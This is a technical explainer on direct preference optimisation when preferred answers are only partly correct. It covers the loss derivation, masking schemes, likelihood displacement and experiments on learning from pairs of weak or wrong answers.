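# Direct preference optimisation when the preferred answers are only partly correct

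## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score well. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss computed directly on the pairs.

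Developers still use DPO, though less at the frontier than for open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Lambert thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one.

### From example answers to pairs

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

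$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

Before any preference training, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable, by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ over the examples. The resulting model, called the supervised model or SFT model, will imitate good answers poorly if the examples are few or poor. This affects the next stage, because the same model usually supplies the answers used there.

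In the original method, the supervised model produced two answers to each prompt and a person chose between them, but automatic scoring has since become common. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional procedure, which is to sample $n$ answers to a prompt, score each with a reward model, and pair the highest scorer with the lowest. Five samples are often enough. When Xiao, Ye and colleagues increased the number from 5 to 200 per prompt under this rule, results fluctuated or declined. They got better results by taking the rejected answer from about two standard deviations below the mean score instead of using the lowest scorer.

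The scorer depends on the task. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent Japanese model family, describes a judge model that gives most answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 10. For factual writing, *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by the share of its sentences that a trained annotator model labels correct. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025), a method for training models to write the circuit-description language Verilog, simulates the generated circuit and a reference circuit on the same random inputs and compares their outputs.

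All these procedures rank answers against one another. The higher-ranked answer in a pair is labelled preferred and the lower-ranked one rejected, so the best of five bad answers is still labelled preferred. Some recipes also require a minimum score. For safety data, the LLM-jp-4 developers kept a pair only if its better answer scored above 3.

### From a preference to a loss

To turn a ranking into something trainable, DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

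$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward counts. Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%, whether the two rewards are 12 and 10 or −10 and −12.

The second ingredient comes from RLHF. There the aim is a high reward without straying far from the starting point:

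$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution:

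$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. It sums over every possible answer to the prompt, which takes far too much computation.

Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

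$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. This cancellation requires two complete answers to the same prompt. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which derives DPO again at the level of tokens, relies on the same condition.

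What remains contains only quantities that a computer can read off the two models. The log-ratio of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the reference model:

$$\rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With $y_w$ for the preferred sample and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the margin and the loss for a pair are

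$$m=\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m).$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that, some steps later, the preferred sample has become about seven times as probable ($\rho=2$) and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable ($\rho=-3$). The margin is then 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. The loss would also fall if both log-ratios fell, provided the rejected sample's fell further. So although one part of the update pushes the preferred sample's probability up, that probability can still drift down, and Lambert warns that this can happen in real runs.

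### The loss token by token

Since an answer's probability is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\rho(y)=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Nothing prevents grouping the terms. If an answer divides into components $c_1,\dots,c_K$, meaning parts that someone can judge separately, such as sentences or reasoning steps, then

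$$\rho(y)=\rho(c_1)+\rho(c_2)+\dots+\rho(c_K),$$

where each $\rho(c_k)$ collects the terms for that component's tokens, with everything earlier in the answer as context. Gu and colleagues write out this sum for sentences. It is an identity and changes nothing about DPO, but it makes visible how much of the margin each part of an answer contributes.

The gradient says how a small training step changes the model. The reference model is frozen and drops out, which leaves

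$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first sum pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred sample, and the second pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected sample.

The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is a single number for the whole pair. The term $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.38 at the margin of 0.5 in the example above. It approaches 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and 0 when the ranking is already secure, so securely ranked pairs contribute almost nothing. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. The weighting varies between pairs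 but not between the tokens of one answer. Token probabilities still change by different amounts because each token has its own gradient, but that gradient is multiplied by the same coefficient in a correct sentence as in the false one after it.

### Preferring an answer and approving its parts

According to *QiMeng-SALV*, standard DPO "inherently assumes the absolute correctness of the preferred samples". That statement contains two claims, only one of which is correct.

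Taken as a claim about the derivation, it is wrong. The derivation requires comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward, and it is silent on whether any answer is correct. A pair of answers with rewards of −10 and −12 is perfectly good data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that even the Bradley-Terry assumption is dispensable if the aim is only to describe where the loss leads. Treating preferred and rejected samples as independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, they find that the loss is lowest for

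$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Direct preference optimisation raises the relative probability of answers that appear more often among the preferred samples than among the rejected ones, and the larger the difference, the larger the increase. This includes faulty answers that are usually preferred over worse ones.

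Reading a preference for a whole answer as approval of each of its tokens introduces the assumption of correctness. It is easy to read the preference this way because the gradient gives all tokens of the preferred sample the same positive coefficient. But the update is right for every part only if every component of the preferred sample should become more probable and every component of the rejected sample less probable. Gu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails whenever the samples are neither wholly right nor wholly wrong. On the rejected side, a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning leads DPO to penalise the entire output, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

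Training can still succeed when this assumption fails. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes DPO as leaving the assignment of credit to individual tokens implicit, which does not mean that no credit is assigned. A single pair does not show which tokens made one answer preferred, but many pairs together might, if a given error appears more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues proves that a model trained with DPO can in principle represent any token-by-token rewards, up to differences that leave the best policy unchanged.

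It also gives an example, in which the researchers took a correct summary of a forum post about a job offer and planted two errors in it, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. They then computed each token's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, under a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on whole-summary preferences. The planted errors stood out, while the values of the other tokens hardly changed. This is a single qualitative example with errors inserted by hand, and the researchers call for a larger study. Still, it shows that preferences between whole answers can carry some information about their parts. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm the errors in preferred answers do, and some have found that models improve when trained on pairs whose better answer is itself poor.

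### Weak supervised models and hard prompts

The assumption that the preferred answer is correct often holds with a strong supervised model, at least where a task has definite right answers, because at least one of several samples will usually be free of errors. *QiMeng-SALV* attributes the assumption's failure in circuit design to the shortage of Verilog code for supervised fine-tuning. The developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 135,000 modules and sampled five candidates per prompt. On RTLLM v1.1, a benchmark of 29 design tasks, the supervised model had on average a 65% chance of producing at least one fully correct module in five attempts. In the other 35% of cases, even the top-ranked candidate would contain an error.

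The chance that every sampled answer contains an error rises quickly as models get weaker or answers get longer. Suppose an answer has ten components and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. About 60% of its answers are then fully correct, and five samples will all contain an error only about 1% of the time. At 80% per component, only 11% of answers are fully correct, and all five samples contain an error 57% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. In factual prose, all five samples are likely to contain errors, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Gu and colleagues started from got only about half of its sentences right on their test questions.

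When no sample is fully correct, the pairs also lack the answer the developer wants. Pan and colleagues observe that DPO has no explicit gradient signal towards good answers missing from the comparisons. Under their theorem, the probability of such an answer stays exactly constant. That cannot hold in a real network, where answers share parameters, but DPO still lacks an explicit signal towards the missing answer.

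One remedy is to drop every pair whose preferred answer is only partly correct. In experiments on hard questions, *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) discards each question that the model failed in all eight attempts, so every remaining question has both a correct and an incorrect answer to pair. The correctness assumption then holds, at least for the final answer, but the questions that the model cannot yet answer produce no pairs. In the Verilog data, the preferred module was fully correct in 263,000 pairs and only partly correct in 110,000. A strict filter would therefore remove about 30% of the pairs, including every pair from prompts on which all five candidates had a fault.

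Losing hard prompts may harm training less than it seems. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, ranked prompts by difficulty, using the mean reward of ten sampled answers, and trained models with DPO on either the hardest quarter or an equal number of easier prompts. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 general instructions. The win rate of a supervised model from the Tülu 3 family rose from 18.1% to 24.2% with the hard prompts and to 29.5% with the easier ones. Leaving the hardest quarter out of the full training set also improved the result slightly. For the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two sets gave nearly the same win rate, 34.3% with the hard prompts and 34.8% with the easier ones.

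The same experiments give little support to the obvious explanation that errors in the preferred samples cause the weaker model's trouble. Choosing the preferred answer from 20 samples, or taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model, brought no overall gain on the hard prompts. The benchmark also measures average quality on everyday requests. Filtering out hard prompts could do more harm when a developer wants the model to learn to design circuits it cannot yet design, because the filter removes exactly those prompts.

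## What the standard loss does to a partly wrong answer, and what a mask changes

Suppose a prompt asks for four facts about Marie Curie, and the supervised model writes two answers of four sentences each. Each sentence counts as one component.

| Component | Preferred sample | Rejected sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was born in Warsaw. (right) | She was born in Warsaw. (right) |
| 2 | She won two Nobel Prizes. (right) | She won three Nobel Prizes. (wrong) |
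| 3 | She discovered uranium. (wrong) | She discovered polonium. (right) |
| 4 | She died in 1934. (right) | She died in 1943. (wrong) |

The first answer has three correct sentences and the second has two, so a checker that counts correct sentences labels the first as preferred. At the start of training the margin is zero, so with β = 0.1 the update multiplies the log-probability gradient of each sentence by +0.05 (0.1 × 0.5) in the preferred answer and by −0.05 in the rejected one.

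Component 1 has the same words after the same prompt in both samples, so its two gradients are identical and cancel. They would cancel only partly if the shared sentence came last, after different text. On components 2 and 4, the update pushes up the probability of the true sentence and pushes down that of the false one, as the developer wants. On component 3, it pushes up the false claim about uranium and pushes down the true sentence about polonium, with the same weight as the correct updates.

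These backward lessons are a minority, at least in a simple case where a model gets each component right half the time, independently of the others, and the checker prefers whichever of two samples has more right components. Among pairs where one sample is right on a given component and the other is wrong, the preferred sample has the wrong version in one pair out of seven if answers have four components, and in about 29% of pairs if they have ten. Standard training thus favours the right version on average, but the backward lessons offset part of the correct ones, leaving a net push of about 71% of its full strength with four components and 42% with ten. Errors in real answers are not independent, and developers who pair the best of several samples with the worst will see fewer backward lessons.

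### Leaving components out of the loss

A mask removes chosen tokens from the margin. Write $\rho_{w,t}$ and $\rho_{l,t}$ for the log-ratios of single tokens in the preferred and rejected samples, and let $M$ be 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a masked one. The general masked loss is

$$m_M=\beta\Big[\sum_t M_{w,t}\,\rho_{w,t}-\sum_t M_{l,t}\,\rho_{l,t}\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_M=-\log\sigma(m_M).$$

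If every $M$ is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. Masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still learns "She died in 1934" as the continuation of an answer that says Curie discovered uranium.

The correctness mask, which Gu and colleagues use for factual prose, keeps the right components of the preferred sample and the wrong components of the rejected one. The contrast mask comes from *QiMeng-SALV*, where the components are a circuit's output signals. It keeps a component, in both samples, only if the preferred sample gets it right and the rejected sample gets it wrong. The table below shows the weights in the Curie example at a margin of zero, with the preferred sample's weight first in each cell.

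| Component | Standard loss | Correctness mask | Contrast mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right in both) | +0.05, −0.05 (cancel) | +0.05, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 (right, wrong) | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.05, −0.05 |
| 3 (wrong, right) | +0.05, −0.05 (backwards) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 (right, wrong) | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.05, −0.05 |

Both masks drop component 3, so neither trains the model in the wrong direction there. They differ on component 1. The correctness mask drops the rejected sample's copy of the Warsaw sentence because it is right, which leaves nothing to offset the upward push on the preferred sample's copy. The effect is a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on that sentence. This does no obvious harm because the sentence is true, but the model may have little left to learn from it because both samples already contained it. The contrast mask leaves the sentence alone.

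The masks would also differ on a component that both samples got wrong. The standard loss raises the probability of the preferred sample's error and lowers the probability of the rejected sample's error. The correctness mask only does the latter, and the contrast mask does neither.

A developer often has little choice between the two masks, because the contrast mask needs components that correspond across the samples. Verilog has these, since every version of a circuit must have the same named outputs. If two free-form biographies have different numbers of sentences on different subjects, a checker can judge each sentence but cannot match it with a counterpart. The correctness mask works in both cases.

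Neither mask learns anything from component 3, although the pair contains a right version and a wrong one. Swapping the two samples' roles on that component would use it:

$$m=\beta\big[\rho(w_2)+\rho(w_4)+\rho(l_3)-\rho(l_2)-\rho(l_4)-\rho(w_3)\big],$$

where $w_k$ and $l_k$ are component $k$ in the preferred and rejected samples. The selection rule in *QiMeng-SALV* leaves room for this, since it requires only that some signal be right in one sample and wrong in the other. The same two circuits would qualify again in reverse order, with signal 3 as the contrast. One method for images swaps roles in a similar way inside and outside a region of the picture.

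A mask also changes how strongly the update pushes on the remaining tokens. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the standard margin into a part $k$ from the kept tokens and a part $h$ from the masked ones. The standard update is proportional to $\sigma(-k-h)\,\nabla(k+h)$ and the masked update to $\sigma(-k)\,\nabla k$. Suppose that after some training the true sentences in the Curie pair contribute $k=0.8$ and the uranium error, which the model has also learned, contributes $h=0.6$. The sigmoid factor is then $\sigma(-1.4)\approx 0.20$ in the standard update and $\sigma(-0.8)\approx 0.31$ in the masked one. The learned error raises the standard margin, so the standard loss pushes on the true sentences about a third less strongly than the masked loss does. If the model had instead moved away from the error, so that $h=-0.6$,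 the standard factor would be 0.45 and the mask would weaken the push.

### When both answers lose probability

A weight of +0.05 on a sentence does not guarantee that the sentence will become more probable, because the margin can also grow while both log-ratios fall. The example so far has left out this possibility.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a case in which the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.05, the ratio between them rises from 4 to 16, and with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.14. If training instead changes them to 0.2 and 0.001, the preferred answer loses half its probability, but the ratio rises to 200 and the margin is 0.39, so the loss is lower than in the first case. The combined probability of all other answers has then grown from 50% to about 80%.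 Cho and colleagues show that the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, as long as the preferred answer's probability stays above zero, however low it is.

Whether a training step has this effect depends on how similar the two answers' gradients are. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected samples. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the approximate change in each after one small step:

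$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is the step size times the usual DPO factor, and the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. If $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $\|g_l\|^2=4$ and the inner product is 1.5, the preferred sample changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5, in units of $C$. Both fall, and the margin still grows. This pattern is common in practice. When Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on summaries of forum posts, both log-probabilities tended to fall together. They also observed that the rejected sample often has the larger gradient.

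In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. It can happen even when training on one prompt with single-token answers. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it would make a certain statement. On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. Within five training steps, "Yes" had gained about 40 percentage points. That reversal was temporary, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no".

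Their explanation rests on how a language model chooses the next token. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and compares it with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. If the stored vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely. The update follows the difference between the two vectors, which removes much of what they have in common, including, presumably, the sense of disagreement. What remains can point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

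For longer answers, the theory leads to a score for the similarity of the two samples, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred and rejected samples. It resembles the condition of Yuan and colleagues, with embeddings in place of gradients, and a high score predicts a fall. To test it, Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset at five levels of the score and trained a model on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the preferred samples' log-probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits that separate the two texts, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

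In their main experiment, which concerned safety, Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above other answers, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers trained each model on 85% of the prompts, only to make it refuse more often. But on those prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

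The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training to make one refusal less likely also made similar refusals less likely, including the preferred one. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate. When Razin and colleagues kept just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. That is only about 18 pairs, so training on less data may explain part of the improvement, but keeping up to 15% gave similar results. When they kept more than that, refusal rates fell again.

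This setting is unusually severe. The researchers chose the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, and they accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following. But pairs of partly correct answers carry some of the same risk, because two samples from one weak model often share most of their content. A fall in the preferred sample's probability would be fine for such pairs if that probability moved to a better answer. For the Curie prompt, the best outcome would be a third answer with polonium in place of uranium, but the loss does not direct the displaced probability towards it.

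### Why a mask does not prevent displacement

With a mask, the margin is still a difference. Under the contrast mask, the Curie pair has the margin $\beta[\rho(w_2)+\rho(w_4)-\rho(l_2)-\rho(l_4)]$, which grows even if the two true sentences become less probable, as long as the log-probability of the two false ones falls further. The formulas of Yuan and colleagues still apply if the gradients of the whole answers are replaced with those of the kept tokens.

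Masking can still make the preferred answer's probability less likely to fall, because much of the problem comes from text that both answers share. Yuan and colleagues use a simplified model to analyse two answers that differ in one token. One DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged, raises the probability of the preferred version of the differing token, and lowers the probabilities of the identical tokens after it. They tested this by training GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer's probability rose when the answer was only the word "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when identical text followed that word, and fell further when that text was longer. A mask on the shared text would remove those terms from the loss. Sentence-level masks remove only some of them, since in component 2 they keep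 the words "Nobel Prizes" after both "two" and "three".

Saini and colleagues measured the effect of a different mask, which drops about 50 of the most frequent token types, such as "the" and the comma. At every saved checkpoint of a DPO run, the gradients of the preferred and rejected samples were less similar with the mask than without it. The researchers say they do not offer the mask as a general cure for the coupling between the two samples. A masked token's probability also still changes, because it depends on the same network parameters as the unmasked tokens.

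The experiment with "No" and "Never" shows that applying the loss to fewer tokens does not guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more likely. Each answer was one token long, the least a mask can select, and the preferred answer, "No", still lost nearly all its probability. Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred answer's probability rises when both answers are single tokens, but their proof treats the hidden embeddings as fixed and assumes that the model starts with its probability spread evenly over a set of candidate tokens. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the embeddings could change, and the models usually started with most of their probability on the preferred token.

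A common remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which pushes the preferred sample up directly. In the safety experiment this prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised refusals more. But when answers are partly wrong, the added term also pushes up the false sentences that the mask had excluded. Cho and colleagues derive a weight of $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$ for the preferred sample's gradient. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part is at least ten times the DPO part. In the Curie pair, the weight on the false sentence about uranium would rise from 0.05 under the standard loss to 1.05. Applying the correctness mask to the supervised term as well would avoid this, because only sentences 1, 2 and 4 would receive the extra push.

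Cho and colleagues prefer to limit how much the loss can gain from the rejected sample. In their method, Bounded-DPO, a mixture of the trained and reference models replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected sample:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l).$$

The mixture cannot drop below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$, however far $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ falls. So for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the preferred sample keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, which is half when λ = 0.5. But this bound protects the whole preferred sample, including its errors. *TAB-PO* (2026) works on individual tokens, with a barrier that protects only preferred tokens whose probability has dropped below a threshold.

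### Predicting preferences and writing better answers

A falling DPO loss does show that something has improved. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out what. They define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's, with the reference model as the baseline. If $P^*$ is the best achievable accuracy and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest achievable average loss, then a model with accuracy $P$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$ satisfies

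$$P^*-P\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*}.$$

A loss within 0.02 of the minimum, for example, guarantees an accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best.

Wills and colleagues stress that high accuracy in this sense does not establish that the model writes better answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected answer 9%, and training changes these to 0.5% and 3%. The ratio has improved from one ninth to one sixth, so the comparison counts as a success. But the model still writes the rejected answer six times as often as the preferred one, and writes the preferred one half as often as before. The measure also does not depend on which components produced the change. In the Curie pair, a model that had learned only to make the uranium sentence more probable would also count as a success. To find out whether the answers have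 improved, a developer has to sample new ones and check them.

Wills and colleagues also identify a limit that a larger network does not remove, which arises because the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single reward. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a reward difference of 1, so A must lead C by 2, and judges should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If they choose it only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though the judges rank the answers consistently. The researchers call their measure of this mismatch triangle-curl. They prove that, when rewards and preferences stay within fixed bounds, any mismatch keeps the loss above its theoretical minimum however large the network is. The result excludes comparisons whose outcome is certain, so it applies more naturally to human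 judges, who disagree with one another, than to a circuit simulator that returns the same result every time.

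## Whether the preferred answer needs to be correct

Several experiments have found that DPO can improve a model even when both answers in each training pair are poor. This suggests that the errors it reinforces in preferred answers do not do much harm.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with scored answers from many models. They removed the answers of every model that people rated about as highly as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, or higher, in online voting, then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. Supervised training on the preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same preferred answers, each paired with a worse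 one, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 57.8 and scored 54.0 after supervised training and 59.0 after DPO.

The delta learning hypothesis is that a difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes. In that case, supervised training on the preferred answer would hurt the model or at best do nothing, while preference training could make the model's answers better than the preferred one.

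The researchers tested this by counting bold section headings, which they could control exactly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer when a prompt asked for bolded sections. The researchers then trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised, on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
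| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The last two rows are controls, which show that the increase comes from the direction of the difference and not from preference training itself. The model with the figure of 81.1 had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs favoured more headings and set no limit. A fault that is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones could grow in the same way.

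A second controlled experiment is closer to ordinary DPO because the preferred answers came from the model being trained, so they contained the same errors it already made. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with a dispreferred one from a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. DPO raised the 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, a small gain that appeared on seven of the eight. Supervised training on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2.

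The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. Its developers had strong models answer about 270,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the supervised model but used no judge. Instead, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the supervised model's average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on the original data. The researchers picked the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu developers had done, so the 0.4 lead means little, but the pairs from the two Qwen models clearly worked about as well as the original ones.

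A "weak" model can still be stronger than the supervised model in one subject. Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average score as the supervised model, but it scored 63.1 on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, where the supervised model scored 31.2. Some of the improvement in mathematics may therefore come from training on the answers of a model that is better at mathematics. Other results are harder to explain this way. The trained model's score on the school-level word problems of GSM8K rose from 76.0 to 79.8 with preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored only 66.2.

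The quality of the preferred answers still mattered up to a point. Preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is 11.4 points worse on average than the supervised model, brought a gain of only 2.1 points. In a further experiment, the researchers built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen models. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones added little. Results improved as the quality gap between the two answers widened, until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale.

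Good preferred answers do not guarantee that the model improves. Only two of the 21 datasets made the model worse, and both had preferred answers from the largest Qwen model, which has 72 billion parameters. The rejected answers came from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, so they too were much better than anything the trained model could write. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during training, which is called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

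### Training on wrong answers only

An answer from a weak model can still be correct. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, removed that possibility. They sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, discarded the correct ones, and built pairs in which a less wrong answer was preferred to a more wrong one. Each of their four tasks had a measure of how wrong an answer was:

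- in a knowledge puzzle, the share of three blanks filled correctly
- in a shortest-path problem, how much longer the proposed path was than the best one
- in a biography, the share of facts that retrieved Wikipedia passages supported
- in a multiple-choice test of common sense, a plausibility score from another model

The researchers used these measures to check ways of ranking answers without knowing the right one. They tried preferring the longer answer, the answer that appeared most often among the samples, and the answer the model gave the higher probability. They also asked a language model to compare two answers directly, in both orders, or to score each from 0 to 5.

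Most of these rankings were poor. Across methods, they agreed with the measures 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than guessing. The best method used GPT-4o's scores, kept only the 10% of pairs with the widest score gaps, and reached 70.9%. GPT-4o was much less reliable at ranking its own wrong answers than those of the other two models, which matters for developers who want a model to rank its own samples.

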